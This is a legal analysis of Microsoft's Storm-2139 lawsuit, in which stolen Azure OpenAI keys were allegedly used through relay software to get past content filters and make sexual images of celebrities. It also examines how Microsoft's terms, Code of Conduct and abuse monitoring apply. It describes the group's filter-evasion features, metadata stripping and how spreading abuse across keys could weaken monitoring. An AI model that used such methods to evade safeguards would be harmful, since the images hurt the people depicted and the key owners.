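# The Azure OpenAI terms of use in Microsoft's Storm-2139 lawsuit

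## The lawsuit and the documents that govern the service

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used stolen customer keys to get into its Azure OpenAI Service and make thousands of harmful images. Microsoft later said these included intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. It tracks the group as Storm-2139. Business customers use the Azure OpenAI Service, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, to run OpenAI models such as the GPT language models and the image generator DALL·E. Microsoft has since folded the service into a larger product, Microsoft Foundry.

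Customers use the service under several contracts and policies. Since the case became public, Microsoft has told the press that the group broke them, but it has not sued anyone for breach of contract. It is suing under federal statutes on computer crime, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, and it also brings two claims under Virginia law. The terms of use therefore have a less direct role in the lawsuit than a reader of Microsoft's announcements would expect.

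### What an API key is, and what Microsoft alleges

A customer's program uses the service by sending it requests over the internet. To get an image, the program sends a text description and settings such as the number of images and their resolution, and it receives a web address for the finished image. Every request must include proof that it comes from a customer. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the fullest public account of the case, this can be a token from Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, or an API key, which is a string of 52 randomly generated numbers and letters. Keys are the default for most Azure services, and customers can look up and manage theirs in their Azure account.

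An API key identifies an account rather than a person, so anyone with a copy can send requests that appear to come from the customer and are billed to the customer. Microsoft compares this system to a lock and key, which gives no protection once a stranger has the key.

Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024. According to a feature it published on 8 May 2025, the team of Phillip Misner, its head of AI incident detection and response, found on a Friday afternoon that someone was using one customer's stolen key to make sexualized images of celebrities. The team revoked the key and soon saw more stolen keys appear on an anonymous message board. The earliest dated act in the complaint took place on 26 July 2024, also a Friday. Microsoft alleges that the misuse lasted until at least September 2024 and would have continued if it had not cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials.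 One paragraph of the filing gives the end date of the scheme's communications as "at least January 2025 DATE", where "DATE" is apparently an unfilled placeholder.

Microsoft admits in the complaint that it does not know precisely how the group obtained all of the keys, but it alleges a pattern of systematic theft from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Its public statements are more definite. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, the January 2025 announcement by Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, Steven Masada wrote that the group exploited "exposed customer credentials scraped from public websites". In the May feature, Microsoft attributes the exposure to the customers, who it says had left the keys on a public platform. These accounts can all be true, since a person who copies a key from a public page and uses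 it has still taken something that belongs to someone else. But they raise the question of whether the customers were careful enough, which matters because the contract makes customers responsible for much of what happens under their accounts.

The group's software let people without an Azure account send image requests through a relay server that attached stolen keys. Some members sold this access to others. Microsoft's February 2025 announcement, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, sorts the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price, and users who made the images. The number of users is uncertain. Microsoft reproduced an anonymous email to its lawyers in which the sender claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but the figure does not appear in the complaint, and the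 sender may well have had a grudge.

CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, a news report from January 2025, noted that neither the first complaint nor the accompanying blog post described what the images showed. Microsoft first mentioned the celebrities in its February filing. Even then, it withheld their names and kept the images and prompts out of its court papers to avoid spreading the material further. That is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders with only Microsoft's description of the images.

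### The defendants

The February complaint names four people. Microsoft alleges that Arian Yadegarnia, who appears to live in Iran, controlled stolen keys, along with a website and code repositories for the group's software. It alleges that Alan Krysiak in the United Kingdom and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam each held stolen credentials and a version of the relay software built for Azure and several other companies' AI services. The relay that Microsoft attributes to Ricky Yuen, in Hong Kong, was set up for Google's cloud with what look like stolen Google keys, and Microsoft leaves Yuen out of its claim for unauthorized access to its own computers. All four identifications come from Microsoft's investigation, and press reports such as Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) attribute them to Microsoft.

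The rest remain "Does", the placeholder name that American courts allow for defendants whom the plaintiff cannot yet identify or does not yet want to name. Doe 3, apparently in Austria, is an alleged provider. Does 4 to 10 are alleged users. Microsoft accuses Does 4 to 7 of making intimate images of celebrities. Does 8 to 10, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, got into the service but did not seem to make anything that the terms forbid. Microsoft is suing them too, so its case against them cannot depend on the content rules.

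Microsoft found that Doe 2 lives in Illinois. It dismissed its civil claims against this person "without prejudice", meaning that it may bring them again, to avoid interfering with a possible criminal case. Microsoft also mentioned a second American, in Florida, whom it has not named for the same reason.

The counts of defendants are not quite consistent. The caption of the February complaint lists the four named people and Does 4 to 10 but omits Doe 3, although several of the complaint's claims are directed at Doe 3. The complaint describes seven users, while the May feature reports that Microsoft counted ten. The feature may have carried over the ten Does of the original complaint, some of whom were providers.

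### The course of the case

Microsoft filed the suit on 19 December 2024 in the Eastern District of Virginia, as case 1:24-cv-02323. *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), the case page on the legal news service Law360, lists Michael S. Nachmanoff as the judge. Microsoft filed the suit under seal so it could ask for emergency measures before the defendants knew about it.

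A Microsoft spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had obtained a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order, which allowed it to seize an internet domain central to the scheme and redirect the traffic to its own investigators. The court also granted expedited discovery, which let Microsoft start collecting evidence early. Microsoft reports that it also obtained a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until a case ends. A judge can grant either order on a plaintiff's provisional showing, without deciding who is right, and the restraining order came before any defendant had a chance to answer.

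The papers became public on 10 January 2025. In response, members of the group guessed at one another's identities in their chat channels, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to those lawyers to blame fellow members. Microsoft says these tips helped it name defendants.

Microsoft filed the amended complaint on 27 February 2025. The law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) describes the complaint as already amended, but the document is labelled "proposed", and its docket number, 39-1, is that of an attachment. Both details suggest that Microsoft was asking for the judge's permission to amend. The judge may have given it, since the case title on Law360's page refers to "Does 4-10", as the February caption does, rather than to the ten Does in the December caption, but no published order confirms this.

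Little has been made public since then. In May 2025 Microsoft was still describing the case as ongoing, with investigators referring other people to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere. Its most recent statement is an entry in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the Digital Crimes Unit's operations that runs to June 2026. The entry, which calls the group "FizzDogg", mentions only the seizure of the group's domains and the loss of its revenue. Microsoft reports arrests and prison sentences elsewhere in the list, such as arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 and sentences in Egypt in February 2026, so their absence from this entry is mild evidence that there were none by mid-2026. As of December 2026 there is no public report of a default (a ruling against defendants who never respond), a final judgment, a dismissal of the case or a criminal charge, although a docket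 entry could have gone unnoticed. On the public record, the facts above are still allegations that no court has tested.

### The governing documents

Microsoft usually says that the group violated the "terms of use", a phrase that also appears, undefined, in the complaint. It refers loosely to five documents that Microsoft cites, none of which has that title. They range from the general contract to rules for particular AI services.

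| Document | What it does | Where Microsoft invokes it against the group |
|---|---|---|
| Customer Agreement | Contract for every Azure customer; sets out the license and the customer's responsibility for its users | Complaint, with long quotations |
| Product Terms | Terms for particular products, here the Azure services | Complaint, by name only |
| Acceptable Use Policy | General limits on the use of Microsoft's services | Blog posts only |
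| Code of Conduct | Rules for generative AI: required safeguards, forbidden uses, forbidden content | Complaint, with long quotations; blog posts |
| Limited Access policy | Eligibility rules for certain AI services and settings | Complaint, in summary |

To use Azure, a person or company has to create an account, give an accurate name, location and contact details, and agree to the Customer Agreement, the main contract. Under the passages Microsoft quotes, the customer gets a limited license to use what it orders, on condition that it complies with the agreement. Those passages also point to the Product Terms for details such as the length of a subscription. Microsoft adds that it offers the Azure OpenAI Service under the terms of the customer's Azure subscription, "including Product Terms for Microsoft Azure Services". Someone who signs up for Azure therefore accepts the Product Terms along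 with the Customer Agreement.

It is less clear whether the Product Terms make the Code of Conduct part of the contract. Microsoft states that all customers of its generative AI services must follow the Code. In describing abuse monitoring, its review of usage for signs that a customer is breaking the rules, it also refers to violations of "the Code of Conduct or other applicable product terms". The word "other" makes sense only if the Code is itself one of the product terms, and so part of the contract. But the same filing lists the Customer Agreement and the Product Terms under "Contractual Restrictions" and the Code under "Conduct Guidelines and Policies", alongside a Transparency Note. A defense lawyer could argue from that arrangement that the Code is not part of the contract. The contractual reading still looks stronger, because the Code gives commands (customers and users "must NOT"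 do the things it lists), while the Transparency Note mostly advises customers to avoid or think carefully about risky uses. Microsoft did not include a quotation from the Product Terms that would have helped to settle the point.

The Code forbids any use inconsistent with "any applicable Limited Access Requirements", so a customer who breaks a condition of access also breaks the Code. Microsoft applies Limited Access both to the service as a whole, which it opens only to customers who meet its criteria, and to certain settings within it. Only customers with further approval get full control over the content filters, the software that checks prompts and outputs for harmful material.

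The remaining document is the Acceptable Use Policy. In cloud contracts generally, such a policy lists what no customer may do with the provider's systems, whether or not AI is involved. Microsoft cited the policy prominently in public. Masada wrote in January that the group's activity "directly violates" American law, the Acceptable Use Policy and the Code of Conduct, and Microsoft paired the two documents again in February. But the complaint it filed that month never mentions the policy, so it doesn't show how the policy is connected to the other documents. The omission probably does little harm to Microsoft's case, since the Code deals with the images at issue much more specifically.

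All of these documents get their contractual force from the customer's acceptance of the Customer Agreement, and the customers who accepted it are the companies whose keys the group took. Microsoft's complaint does not allege that Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Yuen, Tấn or any of the Does agreed to it. The Code's restrictions cover "users" as well as customers, but that does not mean every user agreed to them. The only contracts on which Microsoft bases a claim are its contracts with customers.

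## Who may use the service and who answers for its keys

Only a customer can break a contract with Microsoft. For the first year and a half after the Azure OpenAI Service's general release, a company had to pay for Azure and have Microsoft approve both it and its planned use to become a customer of the service. Microsoft dropped the approval requirement for most customers in the summer of 2024, in roughly the same weeks when Storm-2139 was allegedly using stolen keys.

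### Limited Access in 2024 and 2026

On its general page about Limited Access, Microsoft restricts Limited Access services to "managed" customers, meaning those that work directly with a Microsoft account team. They must register and may use the service only for the purpose they chose when registering. At least some of this is contractual, since Microsoft's terms for preview products refer to "Limited Access Services terms" within the Product Terms.

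The trade news site CIO Dive reported that businesses still had to apply and describe their intended use when Microsoft made the Azure OpenAI Service generally available in January 2023. Microsoft could refuse applications with a high potential for misuse. Microsoft's example was an application that let unauthenticated users generate "unconstrained content on any topic". Storm-2139 allegedly ran a similar service eighteen months later using other companies' keys.

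In mid-2024, Microsoft still limited the service to approved enterprise customers and partners, according to its policy page *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*. Applicants had to attest to every use they planned and submit another form to add a new one. Microsoft vetted them and kept "sole discretion" over whom to admit. Changing the content filters or abuse monitoring required further approval, which Microsoft offered only to managed customers and partners, with extra limits on what they could do.

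Posts on Microsoft's support forum narrow down when this changed. On 20 July, Shitrit (2024) complained in *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working* of broken links to the form and an error when setting up the service. A Microsoft employee replied the next day with an application link, so staff still treated the form as necessary. On 24 September, another user in the thread quoted the policy page's new wording, "all Azure customers are eligible", and asked whether the form was still needed. On 16 February 2025, a volunteer moderator confirmed that the form was no longer needed, in reply to a similar question from Efff dd (2025) in *OpenAI per Subscription*.

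The policy page therefore changed between 21 July and 24 September 2024, while the alleged misuse ran from 26 July to at least 17 September. There is no evidence that the two are connected, and people using other companies' keys did not need a form. Because the periods overlap, nobody can tell from the public record which version applied on the day a particular image was made. Microsoft had almost certainly vetted the earliest victims under the old rules, since they already had working keys in July.

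In the 2026 version of the policy, Microsoft opens the service to all Azure customers by default and permits every use consistent with the Product Terms and the Code of Conduct. Customers have to register only if they want a model Microsoft has designated as Limited Access, or if they want to modify abuse monitoring or the "guardrails", its new name for content filters. One such model is o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. In September 2025 Microsoft also required registration for the coding model gpt-5-codex, but customers already approved for models such as gpt-5 did not have to apply again. Microsoft kept the older system longer for public bodies. Its *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud*, a form still online in September 2025, limits customers to the uses they list on it.

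Most customers once had to register each use with Microsoft, but they may now use the service for anything Microsoft's rules do not forbid. The Code of Conduct therefore matters more, because a Microsoft reviewer no longer checks an ordinary customer's plans first. The 2026 Product Terms also make clear that the Code is part of the contract for current customers. Under *For Online Services*, the section that covers Microsoft's online services generally, customers "must" use its AI services in accordance with the Code.

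Paragraph 45 of the amended complaint does not fit this history well. In it, Microsoft calls the whole Azure OpenAI Service "a Limited Access service", with access and use subject to its eligibility criteria, but it filed that description in February 2025, at least five months after opening the service to ordinary Azure customers. The lawyers may have relied on outdated documentation, since Microsoft's general page on Limited Access still listed Azure OpenAI in July 2025. The description is also defensible if read very literally, because being an Azure customer is an eligibility criterion of sorts. The events in the case began under the old rules, but the paragraph is in the present tense, and a defendant could use it to argue that Microsoft overstated how carefully it chose its customers.

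### What a stolen key carries with it

An Azure account, access to the Azure OpenAI Service and permission to turn off its content filters are separate. Anyone who accepts the Customer Agreement can open an account. In mid-2024, account holders needed separate approval to use the service, but now they usually don't. All customers of the service can adjust how severe content must be before the filters act on it, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off.

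Microsoft normally stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. In a footnote to the complaint, it explains that some customers handle confidential or legally regulated data and do not want its staff to see it. These customers can apply separately to modify the monitoring if harmful output or misuse is unlikely. If a customer has approval to turn monitoring off and does so, Microsoft stores none of that customer's prompts or outputs.

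Someone with a stolen key gets the same access as its owner without going through any vetting the owner did. If Microsoft had approved the owner's request to turn off abuse monitoring, the thief's prompts would also escape review, and Microsoft would have no stored copies to investigate. Microsoft would have granted that approval because it considered the owner unlikely to cause harm, and that reason would not apply to the thief. The thief probably could not loosen the settings further with the key alone, because keys are for content requests and Microsoft provides a separate interface for managing an account's resources.

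Microsoft does not state in the complaint whether any victim had approval for weaker safeguards. The design of the group's software suggests that some did not. Microsoft alleges that the software could detect when the service had rejected a prompt, a feature that would be of little use on an account with its filters off.

### The license and the end-user clause

Microsoft quotes the Customer Agreement's limits on what a customer may do in paragraphs 48 and 49 of the complaint. The license is "solely for Customer's own use and business purposes", and the customer generally cannot transfer it. The customer must not reverse engineer a product or "work around any technical limitations" in it. The customer also must not rent, lend or distribute the product, or use it to offer hosting services to others.

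Members of Storm-2139 allegedly did most of these things: they worked out how to get past the filters, and some of them sold access. But the bans apply to the "Customer", which the agreement defines as the entity named on the account.

The 2026 Azure Product Terms forbid customers to "resell or redistribute" Azure services but let them open those services to third parties as part of their own applications. The customer must then ensure that those third parties follow the terms. A customer that merely sold strangers access to its key would struggle to qualify for this exception.

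After a theft, the end-user clause matters most. Under it, the customer controls its end users' access and is "responsible for any use of the Products that does not comply" with the agreement. Microsoft does not quote the definition of an end user in the complaint, but a copy of the agreement from a British public contract of about 2023–24 has an identical end-user clause and includes the definition. It defines an end user as "any person Customer permits to use a Product or access Customer Data", which plainly excludes a thief.

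The words "any use" could cover only use by people the customer lets in, since the clause is headed "End Users" and begins with them. Read literally, they would also make the customer responsible for a thief's use. Microsoft's older Online Subscription Agreement, from March 2019, gives the literal reading some support. It made customers responsible for end users and "their use" of the product, so Microsoft had narrower wording available and did not use it in the Customer Agreement. The narrower reading still seems more natural, because a clause about end users would be an odd place to make every customer responsible for use by thieves, but Microsoft could argue otherwise.

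### Duties to protect keys, and advice about them

The 2019 agreement was also much clearer about credentials. It made customers responsible for "maintaining the confidentiality" of any that were not public and required them to report possible misuse promptly. The general terms in the British copy of the Customer Agreement have no equivalent sentence. They list the customer's "account authentication credentials" as confidential information, but each party promises to protect only the other's confidential information, so this clause obliges Microsoft, but not the customer, to protect the customer's keys.

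The customer's duties are in the Data Protection Addendum, which is part of the Customer Agreement and overrides the agreement's general terms where they conflict. The April 2025 version requires customers to notify Microsoft promptly of "any possible misuse" of their accounts or credentials (Microsoft, 2025). It also makes them responsible for security measures in the components they provide or control, such as their own applications on Azure.

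An application with a key written into its code might well come under that second duty. The customer could dispute this, though, because the addendum applies only to data processing in environments that Microsoft and its subprocessors control, and a copy of the code on another public website is outside them. This version of the addendum took effect more than six months after the alleged misuse of the Azure service, so it does not establish what the victims had agreed to at the time.

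Microsoft gives customers far more specific security advice, some of which it quotes in paragraphs 77 and 78 of the complaint. It tells them to check code and training material for live keys before publishing, and not to store keys unencrypted. For systems in regular business use, it recommends switching to its Entra ID sign-in. It advises customers who keep using keys to monitor who has them and replace them regularly.

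All of this reads like advice rather than a contractual duty. Microsoft uses the verbs "advises" and "counsels", and one quoted warning concerns unauthorized use of "your search service", so it apparently comes from the guidance for a different Azure product. Keys are the default, so a customer who never moved to Entra ID was using the method Microsoft had set up.

Ignoring the advice could still hurt a customer in a dispute. The British copy of the Customer Agreement caps each side's liability for a subscription at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, but the cap does not apply to gross negligence. Microsoft could cite its warnings as evidence that leaving a live key in public code was grossly negligent, though one forgotten key probably would not meet that standard.

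### An example: a key left in public code

Suppose a company accidentally publishes its key in some code. A stranger finds the key and uses it to make sexual images of a celebrity, which the Code of Conduct bans.

The stranger may have broken laws but has not breached the Customer Agreement, because they never accepted it. The company did not make the images, but publishing the key would have broken the 2019 agreement. It is hard to find a term in the newer general terms that the company clearly broke. If it noticed the misuse and kept quiet, it would breach the addendum.

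The company may also be responsible for the images, depending on how one reads "any use". Even on the broad reading, being "responsible" for a stranger's conduct might mean that the company bears the cost without having broken the Code itself. A related problem would arise if the celebrity sued Microsoft. Customers promise to defend Microsoft against claims that "Customer's use" of a product broke the law or harmed someone, but a thief's use is hard to describe as the customer's.

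Microsoft bills the company, at least at first. Under the 2026 Azure Product Terms, Microsoft meters usage and either deducts it from a prepaid balance or invoices for it monthly. A prepaid balance does not limit the loss, because Microsoft invoices for whatever exceeds it. The payment clauses have no exception for stolen keys. The company could argue that the prepayment clause allows deductions only for "Customer's usage", and that this usage was somebody else's. The argument would be weaker for a pay-as-you-go customer, because it pays for the amount of the service "consumed".

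The customers in this case seem to have faced this problem. Microsoft alleges that the group drained customers' account balances and deprived them of tokens they had already paid for. Tokens are the units of text by which Microsoft meters use of the models. Elsewhere in the complaint, Microsoft counts the value of the stolen services toward its own losses. The loss would seem to be the customers' if they paid for that usage, and Microsoft's if it refunded them. Microsoft does not say in the complaint which happened.

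The company's access is also at risk, because Microsoft tracks abuse by account. When Microsoft confirms a pattern of abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension or termination. Under the 2026 terms, Microsoft may limit a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer's use *or* the resulting content violates the Code. Under that wording, Microsoft might not need to show that the customer was at fault.

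If Microsoft suspends a service for a breach of the Acceptable Use Policy, it may do so only to the extent reasonably necessary, and it must give reasonable notice unless it believes the suspension has to be immediate. The only step toward the affected customers that Microsoft describes in its Storm-2139 complaint is canceling and replacing their credentials, which shuts out the thief and leaves the customer with a working account.

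The example assumes that the company was careless, which may not be true of every victim, since Microsoft does not know how the group got every key. In the complaint, it mentions both tools that search public code for keys and theft from secure systems during data breaches. It adds in a footnote that at least one defendant has been active on a website known for trafficking in breached data. A company that lost its key in a break-in would get the same bill as one that had published it, but would have a much better answer to a charge of negligence. Microsoft does not distinguish between the two in the complaint. It calls the customers victims and does not accuse any of them of breaking its terms.

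## What the Code of Conduct forbids

Microsoft's argument that the Storm-2139 images broke its rules rests mainly on its Code of Conduct, which it has rewritten at least twice since the summer of 2024. In the amended complaint, Microsoft describes the Microsoft Generative AI Services Code of Conduct. But when it discovered the misuse in July 2024, an older version was online, the *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft does not state in the complaint when it replaced the older version, so either could apply to a particular image. For sexual images of celebrities, it probably matters little which version applies, since both ban pornography.

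### Three kinds of rule

Paragraphs 53 to 57 of Microsoft's complaint set out duties for customers who build applications, restrictions on how anyone may use the services, and requirements for content.

Customers who build applications must limit inputs and outputs, test for bad behavior, keep meaningful human oversight, watch for fraudulent users and set up feedback channels. They must also tell users when a voice, image or video is synthetic. The July 2024 version did not require this disclosure, and it qualified the other duties with the phrase "as appropriate for the application and circumstances". These duties have little bearing on Storm-2139 because they concern customers' own applications, and no victim built the group's image program.

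The restrictions on use apply to "Customers, users, and applications". In July 2024 the equivalent list applied only to "integrations" with the service, a term that fits a customer's product better than a person using a stolen key. Among other things, the restrictions forbid using the services to stalk or harass a person, to manipulate people in harmful ways, or to make decisions without human oversight that could seriously affect someone's job or legal position. They also forbid making money from prohibited content, which might cover the group members who sold access if selling the means to make an image counts as monetizing the image.

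The content requirements matter most in this case. Microsoft bans content that describes, features or promotes sexual exploitation or abuse. It also bans creating anything erotic, pornographic or otherwise sexually explicit, including "sexually suggestive content", depictions of sexual activity and fetish content. Microsoft forbids content that attacks or degrades people because of traits such as gender, race or religion, which is relevant because it alleges that some of the images depicted misogyny. It also bans threats, degrading images and other abuse aimed at particular people or groups.

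Microsoft mostly paraphrases these content rules in the complaint. Its paraphrase bans sexual exploitation "whether or not prohibited by law", but in both the July 2024 version and the 2025 replacement those words cover only the exploitation of children. The version in between may have been broader, or the lawyers may have shortened it carelessly. They also left out the rule closest to the facts of the case, a separate ban on "non-consensual intimate" content that appears in both the July 2024 and 2025 versions.

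### Prompts, filter settings and marks on images

The content rules cover prompts as well as outputs, so someone who asks for a pornographic image breaks the Code even if a filter blocks the request.

The rules also apply whatever the filter settings, so a customer with Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off still may not make pornography. The phrase "regardless of content filter settings" comes from a sentence about Azure AI Content Safety, a separate Microsoft product. A customer might argue that the phrase therefore does not apply to the Azure OpenAI Service, but that argument would probably fail, because the preceding sentence covers everything that goes into or comes out of the service's models and makes no exception for accounts with weaker filters.

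The Code also protects the marks that identify an image as AI-made. The Azure OpenAI Service adds a "CR" symbol to each image, along with metadata that names the service as the source, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Microsoft helped to found. The Code forbids using the services to generate content with the purpose of removing or altering such marks, or of misleading others about whether a Microsoft AI service made the content. It also forbids using the services to detect the marks in order to remove them.

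Microsoft alleges that the group's software could strip an image's original metadata and substitute its own, which is also the basis of a trademark claim. Whether this broke the Code is less clear. The first two rules depend on the person's purpose in generating the image, and the stripping would have happened afterward, on the group's side. Microsoft would need to show that a user already meant to remove the metadata, or to pass the image off as real, when requesting it. This would be easier to show for a user who knew what the software did to metadata than for one who merely wanted an image.

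### Three test cases

The ban on sexually explicit content covers a sexual image of a celebrity who never agreed to it. The ban applies with or without consent, so Microsoft would not have to prove that the celebrity objected. If the image is degrading, the rule against abuse of individuals probably covers it too.

The July 2024 version of the Code of Conduct bans content that "describes, features, or promotes non-consensual intimate activity". Read literally, this means pictures of people doing something intimate against their will. It might not cover a fake image of a celebrity apparently having consensual sex, although the heading, "Non-consensual intimate content", supports a broader reading. Microsoft's *Policies*, which covers consumer products such as Xbox and Teams, is clearer because it expressly bans creating intimate images of someone without their permission, including photorealistic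 ones.

Suppose a customer uses its own key to make an erotic illustration of an invented adult for a novel, in a place where this is legal. The version of the code in the complaint still forbids it. Microsoft mentions no exception for art or fiction there, and the versions before and after it make an exception only for safety work, such as training a filter or testing Microsoft's AI services under its rules for security tests. The customer would have had a better argument in July 2024, when the code banned "sexually graphic" content, including consensual pornography, because a restrained illustration can be erotic without being graphic.

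The Code of Conduct is hardest to apply to a harmless picture made with a stolen key. In its complaint, Microsoft illustrates an ordinary request by asking DALL·E for a picture of Clippy, its old paperclip character, in a cowboy hat. The same picture made with a stolen key would not break the content requirements.

Using a stolen key might still break the Code. Microsoft bans "impersonation to gain unauthorized information or privileges", and sending requests with another company's key looks rather like that. But the ban is part of a rule on deceptive content and fake accounts, and Microsoft does not apply it to stolen keys in the complaint. Microsoft says in the complaint that the three defendants who do not appear to have made banned content gained access unlawfully.

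The July 2024 version allows a more direct argument because it also forbade any use that violated the Acceptable Use Policy, including "any use prohibited by law". This argument is somewhat circular, though, because Microsoft would first have to show that using the key was illegal. The August 2026 text of that policy bans using an online service "to try to gain unauthorized access to" any service or account. Even that wording fits awkwardly, because the thief uses a key to get into the service rather than using the service to break into something else.

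### How Microsoft enforces the rules

Enforcement starts with the content filter. The filter runs each prompt and output through several classifiers, which are models trained to sort material into categories. The main classifiers cover four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and rate the material as safe, low, medium or high in severity. If the rating exceeds the threshold for a category, Microsoft blocks the request and returns an error.

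By default, the service checks output before the customer sees it. A customer can choose a faster setting that returns text immediately while the service checks it, so a warning may arrive after the harmful material. The service also rewrites every DALL·E image prompt by default to reduce risks such as depictions of public figures. Microsoft alleges that the group designed its software to try to prevent this rewriting.

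The filters cover much less than the Code forbids. None of the four categories covers deception, for example, and a severity rating for sexual content can't show whether the person in a picture consented. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers in eight languages, although the service works in many more. Forbidden material can therefore get through, and a customer can't treat the lack of an error message as permission.

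Abuse monitoring looks for repeated problems. As Microsoft describes it in the complaint, the process has four steps:

1. Classifiers flag harmful prompts and outputs, using the categories in the Code's content requirements.
2. Algorithms look for patterns in a customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is.
3. Authorized Microsoft employees may read the flagged material and confirm or correct the software's judgment.
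4. If they confirm enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and may cut off its access.

By July 2025, Microsoft had made the third step largely automatic. An AI model could review a sample of flagged material by default, and employees stepped in only in some cases, such as when the model's confidence was too low. The second step also factored in apparent intent, so repeated attempts to bypass a model's safeguards would raise a customer's abuse score. In May 2026, Microsoft updated its Product Terms to cover the use of automated classifiers, according to its log of revisions, the *Summary of Changes*.

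This system notifies and suspends the account holder, so it affects a key thief only when a suspension stops the key from working. The email may be how the customer first learns that someone else has its key. A thief with several stolen keys can switch to another, and spreading requests across them might also make the abuse on each account look less frequent.

A customer whose key is stolen may fare worse than the thief, because the customer could lose access before explaining the theft. Microsoft does not promise the usual chance to explain when abuse is severe or recurring, and a long series of sexual images of celebrities could easily count as both.

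### The Enterprise Code and the position in late 2026

Microsoft's amended complaint, filed on 27 February 2025, describes a Code that the company had apparently already replaced. The first version of Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct is dated 26 February. It merged the generative AI code with separate codes for face recognition and synthetic speech. Version 2.0 followed on 1 April and added rules for systems that act with little human involvement. These changes don't affect what the rules were in 2024, but they make the complaint an unreliable guide to what customers must do now.

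| Subject | July 2024 version | Version in the complaint | Enterprise Code, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Bans "sexually graphic" content, including consensual pornography | Bans creating erotic, explicit or suggestive content | Bans the content itself, and use of the services in sexually explicit applications |
| Intimate images | Bans "non-consensual intimate activity" | No separate ban mentioned | Bans such activity "whether or not it is sexually explicit" |
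| Impersonation | Bans it when used to gain unauthorized information or privileges | Same | Also bans impersonating anyone without explicit, valid consent |
| Security of access | No specific duty | None mentioned | Requires strong access controls and user authentication |

The new words on intimate images would help cover a picture that is intimate but hardly sexual, such as a faked kiss. It remains unclear whether the ban covers a fake image of apparently consensual activity, because the rule still refers to "non-consensual intimate activity". The impersonation rule might cover some of these images if a realistic fake counts as impersonating the person shown. A celebrity's lawyer could argue that it does, but the same rule separately mentions simulating the "voice or image" of politicians and officials, which suggests that Microsoft did not think "impersonate" always covered images.

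The more important change for key theft is that customers must now ensure that their applications have "robust security and access control measures", including protection for the permissions on their AI resources. Much of Microsoft's earlier guidance on keys was only advice. A company that left a live key in an application's public code today would struggle to argue that it had met this requirement, even if a stranger made every forbidden image.

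Microsoft's August 2026 Product Terms still required customers to follow the Enterprise Code. Microsoft has also adjusted the surrounding rules, according to its change log, which runs to 15 November 2026. In April it added "Guardrails for High-Risk Content" to the services and settings under Limited Access. In June it clarified that customers who run other companies' models through Foundry must also follow the Code, even where Microsoft treats those models as non-Microsoft products.

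The log does not record changes to the Code itself. Version 2.0 is the latest known from public copies, so it is the best guide to the rules on sexual content in late 2026, but Microsoft may have revised the wording since. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, governs how its own models behave, not what customers do with them.

Customers may not be able to rely on an older version of the Enterprise Code if Microsoft tightens it. Under the Product Terms, the terms in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription stay fixed until the subscription ends. But the Code makes customers responsible for complying with "the most current" version, and the Product Terms only link to the Code instead of reproducing it. Microsoft could therefore argue that a new content ban applies immediately, though a customer in the middle of a subscription could reply that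 the promise of fixed terms covers the Code too.

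## How the complaint uses the terms

Microsoft makes seven claims in paragraphs 97 to 159 of the amended complaint, and none is for breach of contract. Early press coverage, such as SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft sues cybercriminal operation that developed tools to bypass AI safety guardrails* (2025), could give the impression that violating Microsoft's policies was a separate ground for the suit. The article reported that Microsoft, in its first complaint, accused the group of violating both US law and the company's policies.

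The table shows whom Microsoft targets with each claim. The last column is partly interpretation, because Microsoft rarely cites a particular term in the claims themselves.

| Claim | Defendants | Part the terms play |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–10 | Help show that only licensed customers may enter |
| Circumvention | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–10 | Help show that the group lacked Microsoft's authority |
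| Trafficking in circumvention tools | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Yuen, Doe 3 | Same as for circumvention |
| False designation of origin (trademark) | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–7 | Content rules suggest that Microsoft did not approve the images |
| Racketeering | The four named defendants, Does 3–7 | Minor: the group avoided paying for a license |
| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property) | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–10 | Help show that the use was unauthorized |
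| Tortious interference | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn, Does 3–10 | Essential: the claim requires a contract |

### Why there is no contract claim

The likely reason is that the defendants used other companies' accounts, and Microsoft does not allege that they ever accepted its terms. American courts sometimes find that a person accepted terms by conduct, for example by continuing to use a website after being clearly notified of them. Acceptance by conduct would be hard to argue here, because the users saw the group's own interface instead of Microsoft's sign-up page.

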